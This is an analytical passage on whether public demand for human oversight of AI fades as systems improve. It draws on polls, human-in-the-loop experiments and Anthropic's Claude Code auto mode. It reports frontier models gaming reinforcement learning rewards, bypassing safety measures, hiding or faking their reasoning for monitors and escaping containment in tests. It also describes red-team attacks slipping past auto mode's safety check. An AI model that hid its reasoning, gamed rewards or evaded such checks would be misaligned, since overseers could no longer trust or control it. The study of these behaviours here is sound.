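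People also feared advanced AI well before it existed. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a report published in January 2019, asked 2,000 Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Thirty-four per cent expected such machines to be harmful on balance, including 12 per cent who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. AI at the time could do very few of these tasks. So the public didn't need to see capable machines to imagine losing control of them, although seeing them may make the danger feel closer.

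### The summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI models had entered real companies' computer systems during tests. Anthropic's disclosures ran from 30 July to 9 September. Pew finished its survey a month before Anthropic's first disclosure, so the plateau in its results can't reflect how people reacted.

Navigator Research has the best before-and-after figures. It asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI was 7 per cent in December 2025, 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October. The August figure is an imperfect baseline because Anthropic had already made its first disclosure, but 10 of the 14 points gained since December came after that poll.

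Other polls also show that opinion was moving. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a survey conducted on 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found a similar change in Britain after a week of public warnings about AI. YouGov surveys people who have signed up for its panel. Roser avoided this method because it can bias the results, so YouGov's figures are less reliable than those from Pew or AP-NORC.

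Half of voters thought AI was moving too fast in one September poll, and 64 per cent of adults did in an AP-NORC poll later that month. The gap isn't evidence of a rise, because different pollsters asked different groups of people.

The disclosures weren't the only possible cause of this shift in opinion. Leaders of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown in the same weeks, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. The six-point rise in support for more regulation is even harder to link to the disclosures, because it could have happened at any time between December and October.

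Politics also affects how people react to advances in AI. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same advances and had access to the same news. A plausible explanation is that a Republican president was arguing against slowing AI down, which gave conservatives a reason to worry less and liberals a reason to worry more. If growing capability does increase concern, it seems to do so much more among liberals than among conservatives.

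### Inside the AI companies

If capability creates demand for control, that demand should be strong among people who see the most capable systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that staff have found difficult or impossible to contain in tests.

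Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model when its attempts succeed. More capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. Models are also getting harder to monitor. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

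Some of the insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

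Employees who discuss safety with a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, and interviews, unlike a survey, can't show what share of the staff they represent. But they have more to lose by taking this position than a member of the public has by answering a poll. They were arguing for limits on the products that fund their salaries, and Anthropic had just become a publicly traded company.

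The staff's concern is only partial evidence that capability itself creates demand for oversight, because they see failed containment tests and misleading reasoning as well as impressive results. Most users never see those failures. The staff's example suggests that people keep wanting control when they can see what goes wrong.

The public usually sees AI's successes before its failures. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and the company publicised it. According to Mills, some people favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for business or science. That may well be safer than releasing the models, but the public would enjoy the results while most of the failures stayed hidden inside the companies, which would strongly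 favour the erosion of public support for human oversight.

### How much the polls can bear

Poll respondents can say that human control is very important without accepting its drawbacks, such as a three-week wait for a benefits decision or a higher taxi fare. Theusch, the truck driver, fears for his job and brought up *The Terminator* when talking about AI, yet said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People like him are still only potential members of the constituency for oversight.

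Salience is a better guide to whether people will act, and AI's salience is low. In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last of 13 issues they said they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was commissioned for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had targeted during his losing campaign for Congress. He had little to gain from such a result. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds. On some questions about AI's effects, around a fifth of respondents say they are not sure. Even after the autumn surge in Navigator's figures, AI was far behind inflation, which 61 per cent put among their top five issues.

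But 21 per cent is about the same as for crime and taxes, and few people think politicians can ignore those. Neither party has claimed the issue yet. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, sees "real potential rewards" for whichever party can convince the public that its approach is right. Although salience is low today, a large constituency could form later if somebody organises it.

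A more serious objection is that capability, job fears and incidents all increased together. Job fears aren't really a rival explanation, because they are one way capability is supposed to create demand for oversight. The incidents are more of a problem. If people want more control because AI models broke into real companies, they are reacting to a visible failure, and a surge in demand after a scandal is compatible with the erosion argument. But the incidents also showed capability, since a weaker model couldn't have broken in. National polls can't separate reactions to the failure from reactions to the capability. A better test is whether AI keeps its place among voters' priorities through a year or two without a scandal.

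Comparisons between users and non-users have a similar weakness. In Navigator Research's poll, frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, by 40 to 26 per cent, while people who used it rarely or never were more anxious than hopeful, by 58 to 11. Yet 62 per cent of frequent users wanted more regulation, only four points below the overall public. The gap between users and non-users must be somewhat wider, because the overall figure includes users. So people can like AI, use it often and still want more regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good experiences make people indifferent to oversight.

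Optimism does seem to reduce demand for regulation, though. ScienceBlog reports that among Annenberg respondents who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country, 43 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 65 per cent of all respondents. If good experiences gradually make users this optimistic, support for regulation could fall considerably without disappearing.

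None of these comparisons shows how using AI changes a person's opinions. People who distrust AI may avoid it, so hopefulness may lead to use rather than result from it. Users may also differ from non-users in age, education or income, all of which could affect their views on regulation. Researchers could get better evidence by following the same people as they start to use AI, or by running an experiment in which they show randomly chosen people a more accurate system and then ask how much human control they want.

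## The argument that oversight should shrink where machines do better

An experiment like that might find that people want less human control over a more accurate system, which wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. A human check takes time and money, and it can introduce new errors. If it introduces more errors than it removes, people who stop asking for it are right to do so, and anyone who calls the change erosion is assuming, without evidence, that the check was worth having.

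### How a competent reviewer can make things worse

Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits office correct half of the errors they see and wrongly change one correct decision in a hundred. With older software that got 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims wrong, they would correct 500 errors and add 90, reducing the total to 590. The current software gets only 50 claims wrong, so they would correct 25 errors and add about 100, raising the total to about 125. Their skill hasn't changed, but they have far fewer errors to correct and still review thousands of correct decisions. To reduce the total number of errors now, they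 would have to wrongly change fewer than one correct decision in 400.

Without review, 25 people a month suffer an error that a caseworker would have corrected, but review would hurt about four times as many other people. So a critic who wants to show erosion has to show that a check would reduce harm overall, which is harder than showing that it would catch some errors. The critic can easily reply that some errors do more harm than others. A wrongful refusal can cause a family to lose its home, while a small overpayment costs the state very little. An office could reasonably accept more errors in total in exchange for fewer wrongful refusals.

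### Formulas against experts

The idea that human judgement can make predictions worse is older than AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways to predict what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts of the case, while in statistical or "mechanical" prediction, a fixed formula combines them.

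Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* found that mechanical prediction almost always equalled or beat human judgement across 136 studies. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average across studies of health and behaviour. The formula did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most studies, then, it was not substantially more accurate, but a formula that only equals an expert is still cheaper to run. People tend to be better at collecting information than at combining it into a single judgement.

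This research compares experts with formulas, but a human overseer sees the machine's answer and can change it. The overseer might therefore keep the good answers and fix the bad ones.

### What happens when people can change the answer

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants predicted how American high school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They could choose estimates from a statistical model or another person, and knew both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

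People chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time when they couldn't change its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But their changes made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. They were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors (60 per cent) than those with smaller ones (64 per cent). Even so, people who could make changes felt more confident in their predictions than people who couldn't.

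These participants had little chance of spotting the large errors, because they saw the same nine facts as the model and couldn't have told from them that a student with an unpromising profile would do brilliantly in the test. A caseworker who can phone a claimant has a better chance, because they can get information the model lacks. Most participants still thought a human should nearly always monitor algorithms that make important decisions, perhaps because people value human control for reasons other than accuracy.

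A larger experiment suggests dividing the work between people and AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid members of the American public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw an AI model's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70 per cent of the statements rated 0.7 were true.

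If the AI's estimate is *x*, someone who simply follows it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Agarwal and colleagues measured how often people were right at each value of *x*, which they called *V*(*x*). A case should go to a person only where

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

This was true for estimates between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When the AI was more certain, they would have done better to follow it, but they didn't, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

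In a second round, people who made every decision with the AI's help were right 72.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.9 per cent when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, which was 1.6 points better than leaving everything to the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. So people improved on full automation, but nearly all of the improvement came from giving them the cases the AI was not confident about.

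That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues projected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with web access. On its own, it would be right 86.4 per cent of the time, and giving a person the final say on every statement would reduce this to 83.0 per cent. The best division of work would send people 13.9 per cent of cases, down from 45.5 per cent, and would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. These figures assume that people respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's, and professional fact-checkers might add more. Still, they support the argument's central claim that the same human check can lose its value as the machine improves.

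Dividing the work would leave the benefits office with fewer errors than either full review or no review. If the caseworkers read only the 120 claims from seasonal workers, they would correct 20 of the 40 errors and add about one, and the monthly total of errors would fall from 50 to about 31. But the office has to know which claims to send them. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate the AI because they had a database of correct answers. If the benefits software is wrong about seasonal workers but reports high confidence, it will never refer their files to a caseworker.

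### Rules that make bad systems look safe

Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't do the oversight that rules assign to them. He also argues that human checks can do harm by reassuring people. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. In his view, these policies let governments use faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems. Washington State, for example, allows public agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". If reviewers can't tell a false match from a true one, the rule mainly makes the technology acceptable, and it also gives agencies and vendors a low-level employee to blame.

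In one example of such review, prison staff in Catalonia, Spain, confirm or modify ratings from RisCanvi, software that estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the software 96.8 per cent of the time, although its positive predictive value is only 18 per cent, meaning that fewer than one in five of the prisoners it flags go on to do what it predicted. The gap between these figures is partly explained by the fact that the agreement rate covers all ratings, including low-risk ones that may well be right, and that even a good tool will raise many false alarms about a rare event. But staff who change about 3 per cent of ratings can't be correcting many of those false alarms.

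Only part of Green's argument supports reducing oversight. If human review was the reason for allowing a risky system, then evidence that the review doesn't work is also a reason to stop using the system. Green rejects simply dropping human oversight and relying on the algorithm, as a benefits office would do if it abolished a useless check but kept the software running. He would bar governments from using an untrustworthy algorithm even with a human reviewer, and would require agencies to produce evidence that any review they propose works.

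### Auto mode in Claude Code

In August 2026 Anthropic removed a human check from Claude Code, its tool in which an AI model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Its reason was that a machine did the job better. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. New sessions on several subscription plans now start in "auto mode", in which a separate automated check reviews risky kinds of action, blocks those it judges dangerous and allows the rest.

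Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change. Users had been approving 97 per cent of requests, and the company suspected that many were clicking without reading. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study through an unnamed research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with psychological research on complacency.

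The most important figure for the argument is that the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Using both checks together would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but it would have interrupted the user dozens of times a session.

Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, since business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 per cent more code changes. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't destroy anything they cared about, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. Each tester saw a single planted command, which was meant to be obviously dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about subtler cases. The study also doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check stopped harmless commands, the rate *f*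 in the inequality above.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, partly fills these gaps. The check in that version blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the AI had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who had carefully reviewed every action. The company has since strengthened the check with the help of Apollo Research, an AI safety firm. Apollo's artificial attacks got through 12 per cent of the time before the changes and 7 per cent afterwards.

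Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model also graded the harm. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and without knowing how often each mode led to a flag, we can't tell which caused more harm per session.

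In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But he notes that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. A shared check also carries the risk that a single weakness will affect everyone who relies on it, whereas thousands of individual reviewers overlook different things.

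On this evidence, auto mode is better than an inattentive reviewer, and most users seem to have been inattentive. No one yet knows whether it is better than a careful one. Anthropic itself recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

This change is only partly erosion. Many users had already abandoned the human check, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. They may have done this more because the interruptions annoyed them than because they trusted the AI. But when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. They had stopped reading individual commands but still controlled the decisions that most affected their work.

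### People who know something the machine doesn't

Two studies of child protection in the United States show human judgement working much better. Staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, often with little information, and some agencies give them a computer-generated risk score to help.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. Call screeners didn't know about the fault, but they often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. Later events suggest they were right. After investigation, the agency offered services in more than half of the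 underestimated cases and in only 15 per cent of the rest.

Screeners were worse at overriding scores that were too high. The software marked the highest-risk cases for investigation, which was mandatory unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Screeners sent 66 per cent of marked cases for investigation, and 57 per cent of those the software had marked by mistake. Many families may therefore have been investigated because of a computer fault, although some of those cases could have merited investigation for other reasons.

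The screeners had advantages that the Swiss participants lacked. They had heard the caller, they could look up the family's records separately, and they had learned the job before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after such a tool is in place would do as well. If they wouldn't, a successful human check could weaken as experienced staff retire, even if the rules stayed the same.

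Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in another child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult an algorithm that predicted the risk that a child would be removed into foster care. Children in those families later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation was the same. Gaps in harm between groups, such as children from poorer and richer families, were about half as large, but this reduction wasn't statistically significant.

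The workers used more than the scores to decide which families to investigate. Their discussion notes suggest that the algorithm saved them from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on recent changes. They could also consider whether a visit would help, which a risk prediction doesn't measure.

The trial is strong evidence for giving social workers an algorithm, but weaker evidence for keeping them in charge of decisions. For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm alone made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills used their data to estimate how it would have performed. They concluded that workers with the algorithm probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, both at protecting children and at avoiding excessive investigation of Hispanic and low-income families.

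These studies and the fact-checking results suggest that average accuracy is the wrong basis for deciding whether to keep a human check. A person who is less accurate than the machine can still improve its decisions if they have different information and know when to use it, while a more accurate person with the same information as the machine may add nothing.

### When less oversight is justified

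Reducing oversight is easiest to defend when an independent party has measured the rare failures, victims can contest the harm, and the institution can reverse the change.

The measurement has to cover unusual cases separately, and it should compare the system's results with and without the human check. By the rule of three, an auditor would need to check 300 claims from seasonal workers and find no errors to be confident that the software gets fewer than 1 per cent of them wrong. At 120 claims a month, that would take two and a half months. The auditor also needs reliable answers to compare the software with, which becomes harder as the software improves. When Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, they found that the answer in the database was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

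Victims can contest a decision only if they know about it, understand the reason for it and can reach someone with the power to change it in time. A benefits claimant might manage this, but a child can't when an agency wrongly decides not to investigate a report about them, and the family often never learns that anyone made the report. An appeal is also little use to someone whose medical records have leaked. The argument for keeping a human check before the decision is much stronger in cases like these.

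An institution that removes a human check can restore it later only if it keeps some people who can still do the work, such as experienced caseworkers. It should also decide in advance what evidence would lead it to bring the check back.

Auto mode is easy to reverse, since users can return to manual approval with a keystroke. The measurements of its performance are less convincing, because Anthropic ran or commissioned most of the tests. Its weakest point is that it can harm outsiders who had no say in which mode the developer used, such as customers whose data an AI agent exposes. Auto mode is therefore easier to justify for a hobby project than for a hospital's live database.

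The manager of the benefits office moved the caseworkers to the phones although no one had measured the errors on seasonal workers' claims. A proper audit would have supported most of that decision. At ten minutes a file, the 120 claims that needed a human reader would have taken one caseworker about 20 hours a month, and the rest of the staff could still have moved.

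## Do people want human control only to catch errors?

Some claimants would object to losing the caseworkers even if an audit showed that the software made fewer mistakes without them. How many would object, and for how long, depends on why people want human control. On the error-correction account, they want it only because it catches mistakes, so demand for it will fall as mistakes become rarer and disappear if the system becomes accurate enough. On the performance-independent account, they also value it for standing, dignity or accountability, so some demand should remain however accurate the system becomes.

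Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that human control corrects, *b* the value people place on correcting errors, and *s* the value they place on human control for all other reasons. The total value of human control is then

*V* = *s* + *b* × *c* × *e*

On the error-correction account, *s* is zero, so *V* falls towards zero as the error rate does. The performance-independent account holds that *s* is positive, but human control also has drawbacks, such as the three weeks that benefits claimants used to wait for a decision. Once errors are rare, people will keep asking for human control only if *s* outweighs those drawbacks. Demand could therefore erode even if the performance-independent account is true, because *s* could be too small.

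### Fair procedures and fallible algorithms

Both accounts have roots in procedural justice theory, which concerns how people judge the way an authority makes a decision, rather than the decision itself. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) summarise this research in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* In the 1970s, Thibaut and Walker argued that people value a say in a decision because it gives them some control over the outcome. Lind and Tyler later argued that a procedure also shows people whether the authority respects them.

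In this research, people judge a procedure fairer when they have had a chance to give their views, even if the chance came too late to change the decision. A desire to correct errors can't easily explain that finding. But fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad result, so better software might reduce interest in procedure by giving fewer people a bad result they didn't deserve. Some interest would remain, because accurate software still refuses many claims, and a correct refusal is still a bad result for the claimant.

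Research on algorithm aversion is similarly mixed. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than a person. If visible mistakes cause this aversion, a system that rarely makes them will face little of it, which is a premise of the erosion argument. In 2018, the same researchers found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much. People seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much, which suggests that *s* is positive but also that a token reviewer might satisfy them.

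Familiarity with AI also affects aversion to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. Overreliance levelled off among people who knew the most. A public just getting used to AI might therefore go from trusting it too little to trusting it too much.

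### Job seekers choose who will judge them

The most direct test of the two accounts comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied 1,919 Americans looking for work. In each of eight rounds, participants chose which of two imaginary hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems wrongly rejected about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The AI either decided alone, made suggestions to a human who decided, or screened the applicants before a human decided among those who passed. A system could also offer an explanation, an appeal to a human after a rejection, an opt-out that gave applicants a human evaluation from the start, or an independent audit for bias. The researchers randomised each feature separately to measure how much it changed the chance that people would choose a system.

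Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised that chance by 28.5 percentage points. Involving a human raised it by 27.2 points, and the difference between the two effects could easily be random. The table shows the effect of each feature in percentage points, and how much it changed as the error rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent.

| Feature | Effect on choice | Change as errors rise | 90% confidence interval for the change |
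|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | +27.2 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 |

Appeal is the clearest test, because a wrongly rejected applicant can use it to get the decision changed. People valued it about as much at an error rate of 10 per cent as at 30. If they valued it only for correcting errors, and *b* and *c* stayed the same, it should have been worth three times as much at the higher rate. Given its average effect of 15.6 points, that would mean roughly 8 points at 10 per cent and 23 at 30 per cent.

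A study can miss a change because its sample is too small or its data are too noisy. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of less than 5 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They would call a feature's value stable only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lay within those limits. Appeal, the opt-out, the audit and explanation all met this standard.

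Involving a human was worth 28.5 points at an error rate of 10 per cent, 28.9 at 20 per cent and 23.9 at 30 per cent. The estimated change from 10 to 30 per cent, −4.6 points, is within the limits, but the interval extends to −6.7, so the data can't rule out a change large enough to matter. The value fell as errors increased, whereas the error-correction account predicts a rise. The drop was not statistically significant when the researchers used a different type of statistical model, so it is weak evidence that people value a human less when a system is worse.

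Another result counts against the error-correction account. When the AI screens applicants first, the human never sees the people it rejects, so can't correct wrongful rejections. Yet this arrangement raised the chance of choosing a system by 25.7 points, compared with 28.7 when the AI only made suggestions. The gap didn't grow as wrongful rejections became more common. However, participants may not have noticed the difference between the two arrangements, because the short descriptions they saw didn't spell it out.

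The error-correction account could still fit these results if people thought appeals were less effective when systems were less accurate. Suppose applicants expected an appeal to correct 60 per cent of errors when the error rate was 10 per cent, but only 20 per cent of errors when the rate was 30 per cent. They would then expect 6 corrections for every 100 qualified applicants in both cases. The researchers didn't say how well appeals worked, so they can't rule this out. They also note that applicants might have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested.

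The larger gap in the evidence is that no system in the experiment had an error rate near zero. Even the best wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, while the benefits software gets 0.5 per cent of claims wrong. If the value of an appeal stayed the same as errors fell to zero, it would still be worth about 15 points. But people may regard both 10 and 30 per cent as unacceptable, and lose interest in appeals only when errors become much rarer.

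The choices were also hypothetical, and participants gave up nothing to get the safeguards. Real applicants may put up with a system they dislike because they need a job. On average, participants were more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring than to agree that those employers had a right to make decisions this way. Companies could therefore mistake a steady supply of applicants for approval.

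### Onlookers and trade-offs

People seem to care less about having a human decide when the decision is about somebody else. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed about 9,000 Americans. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers, either for deciding whether defendants stay in jail before trial or for approving bank loans. For each decision-maker, the researchers randomly varied the share of released defendants who committed crimes or of borrowers who defaulted, and how often white and minority people were wrongly jailed or refused loans.

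When people chose directly between a human and an algorithm that performed equally well on average, they chose the human more often, by 7.6 points for jail decisions and 4.3 for loans. But a majority would choose an algorithm over an otherwise identical judge if its decisions led to a crime rate 8 points lower. Better performance helped humans and algorithms about equally, which implies that the preference for a human was much the same whether both performed well or badly. In the loan scenario, the rates ran from 0 to 10 per cent, so this is some evidence that a small preference for humans persists when rates are near zero.

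But that preference may have been partly a wish for accuracy. Participants who thought humans were both more effective and fairer in the real world chose the judge 63 per cent of the time, and those who thought the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. People may have distrusted the figures they were shown and relied on their own view of who makes more mistakes.

People can value a safeguard highly and still give it up when they have to choose. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked how important it was for people to be able to understand how an AI system had reached its decisions. It is hard to contest a decision without understanding it, though understanding is not the same as human control. In one study, 261 Americans rated how important an explanation was for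 systems that made decisions such as who should get a vaccine or a job, and that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent accurate. Average ratings were at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy, though slightly lower for the more accurate systems.

The results were quite different when more explainability meant less accuracy. In two further studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they leaned towards accuracy, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. In those same conditions, people had rated explanations as more important when they didn't have to give up accuracy to get them. The slider's endpoints may have exaggerated the preference for accuracy, because an explanation is of little use if the decision it explains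 is worthless. The researchers also acknowledge that their instructions heavily emphasised mistakes.

People who had much longer to consider the trade-off gave a more mixed answer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in healthcare, but valued explanations at least as much in other areas. A patient may care mainly about getting the right diagnosis, while someone refused a job also wants to know what to do differently next time. Demand for safeguards might therefore fall faster in hospitals than in benefits offices, even if the software improved equally in both.

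### A small advantage for autonomous drones

Experiments on attitudes to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input, test whether people's moral objections to a machine persist when it performs better. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that Americans' opposition weakened when these weapons offered a military advantage over the alternatives. Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that the experiment tested only conditions that favoured the weapons and left out moral concerns.

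In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) compared several levels of risk and also asked about dignity. They gave 999 Americans a scenario in which a United Nations force had found a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. Participants chose between a drone with a remote human pilot and one whose software selected the target. Without information about accuracy, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds of choosing it. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make this mistake, the odds were ten times as high as under equal risk. Starting from 7 per cent, these odds ratios imply that about 13 per cent chose the autonomous drone under equal risk, and about 60 per cent when it had a modest advantage.

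The low figure under equal risk suggests that most people wanted a human pilot for reasons other than accuracy. Yet many of them gave up that preference for a modest reduction in risk. People more concerned about human dignity were more likely to choose the piloted drone, but many chose the autonomous drone once it was safer. In the formula, *s* was positive but small compared with the value of avoiding civilian deaths. A larger safety advantage didn't significantly increase support for the autonomous drone, so a sizeable minority wanted a pilot even when the pilot was considerably more likely to hit civilians.

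Prior beliefs about errors explain part of the initial aversion. In a separate survey, 300 Americans estimated that the autonomous drone had a 55 per cent risk of misidentifying its target, compared with 37 per cent for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the pilot. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about risk in a later experiment, although overall support was higher in China.

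### More trust and less sense of control

People can trust a government more because it uses AI and still feel that they are losing control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked about 1,200 people in the UK to read descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some described human officials doing the work, and others described AI doing routine tasks with clear benefits. Compared with the human version, the favourable description of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also increased people's sense of losing control by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

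Other participants read about the same benefits along with one of three drawbacks: the state came to depend on the AI, people couldn't properly challenge its decisions, or its workings were opaque. Trust fell below its level in the human version, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Wuttke and colleagues call this possible pattern "failure by success", in which early benefits hide risks that damage support for the system once people notice them.

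This experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts because it never varied accuracy. People can also feel they have lost control without demanding human review. But the results make it less likely that good service simply replaces the wish for control, since trust and unease rose together. They also suggest that people's reactions depend a lot on what they know. Someone who hears only that claims now take a day will probably worry less than someone who also hears that nobody in the office can assess a claim any more.

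### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the decision was about the participants themselves. Job seekers choosing a system to judge them gave human involvement 27 points, while onlookers gave a human judge or loan manager 4 to 8. Participants in the drone experiment could be even more detached, since none lived in the village. The studies differ in many other ways, and none randomly assigned people to be judged or to look on. Still, a gap in this direction makes sense, because people who aren't being judged gain little from being heard but may benefit from fewer crimes or civilian deaths.

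This difference matters politically because most voters are onlookers to most automated decisions. If onlookers respond more strongly to performance, good results could weaken public support for oversight while the people subject to the decisions still want it as much as before.

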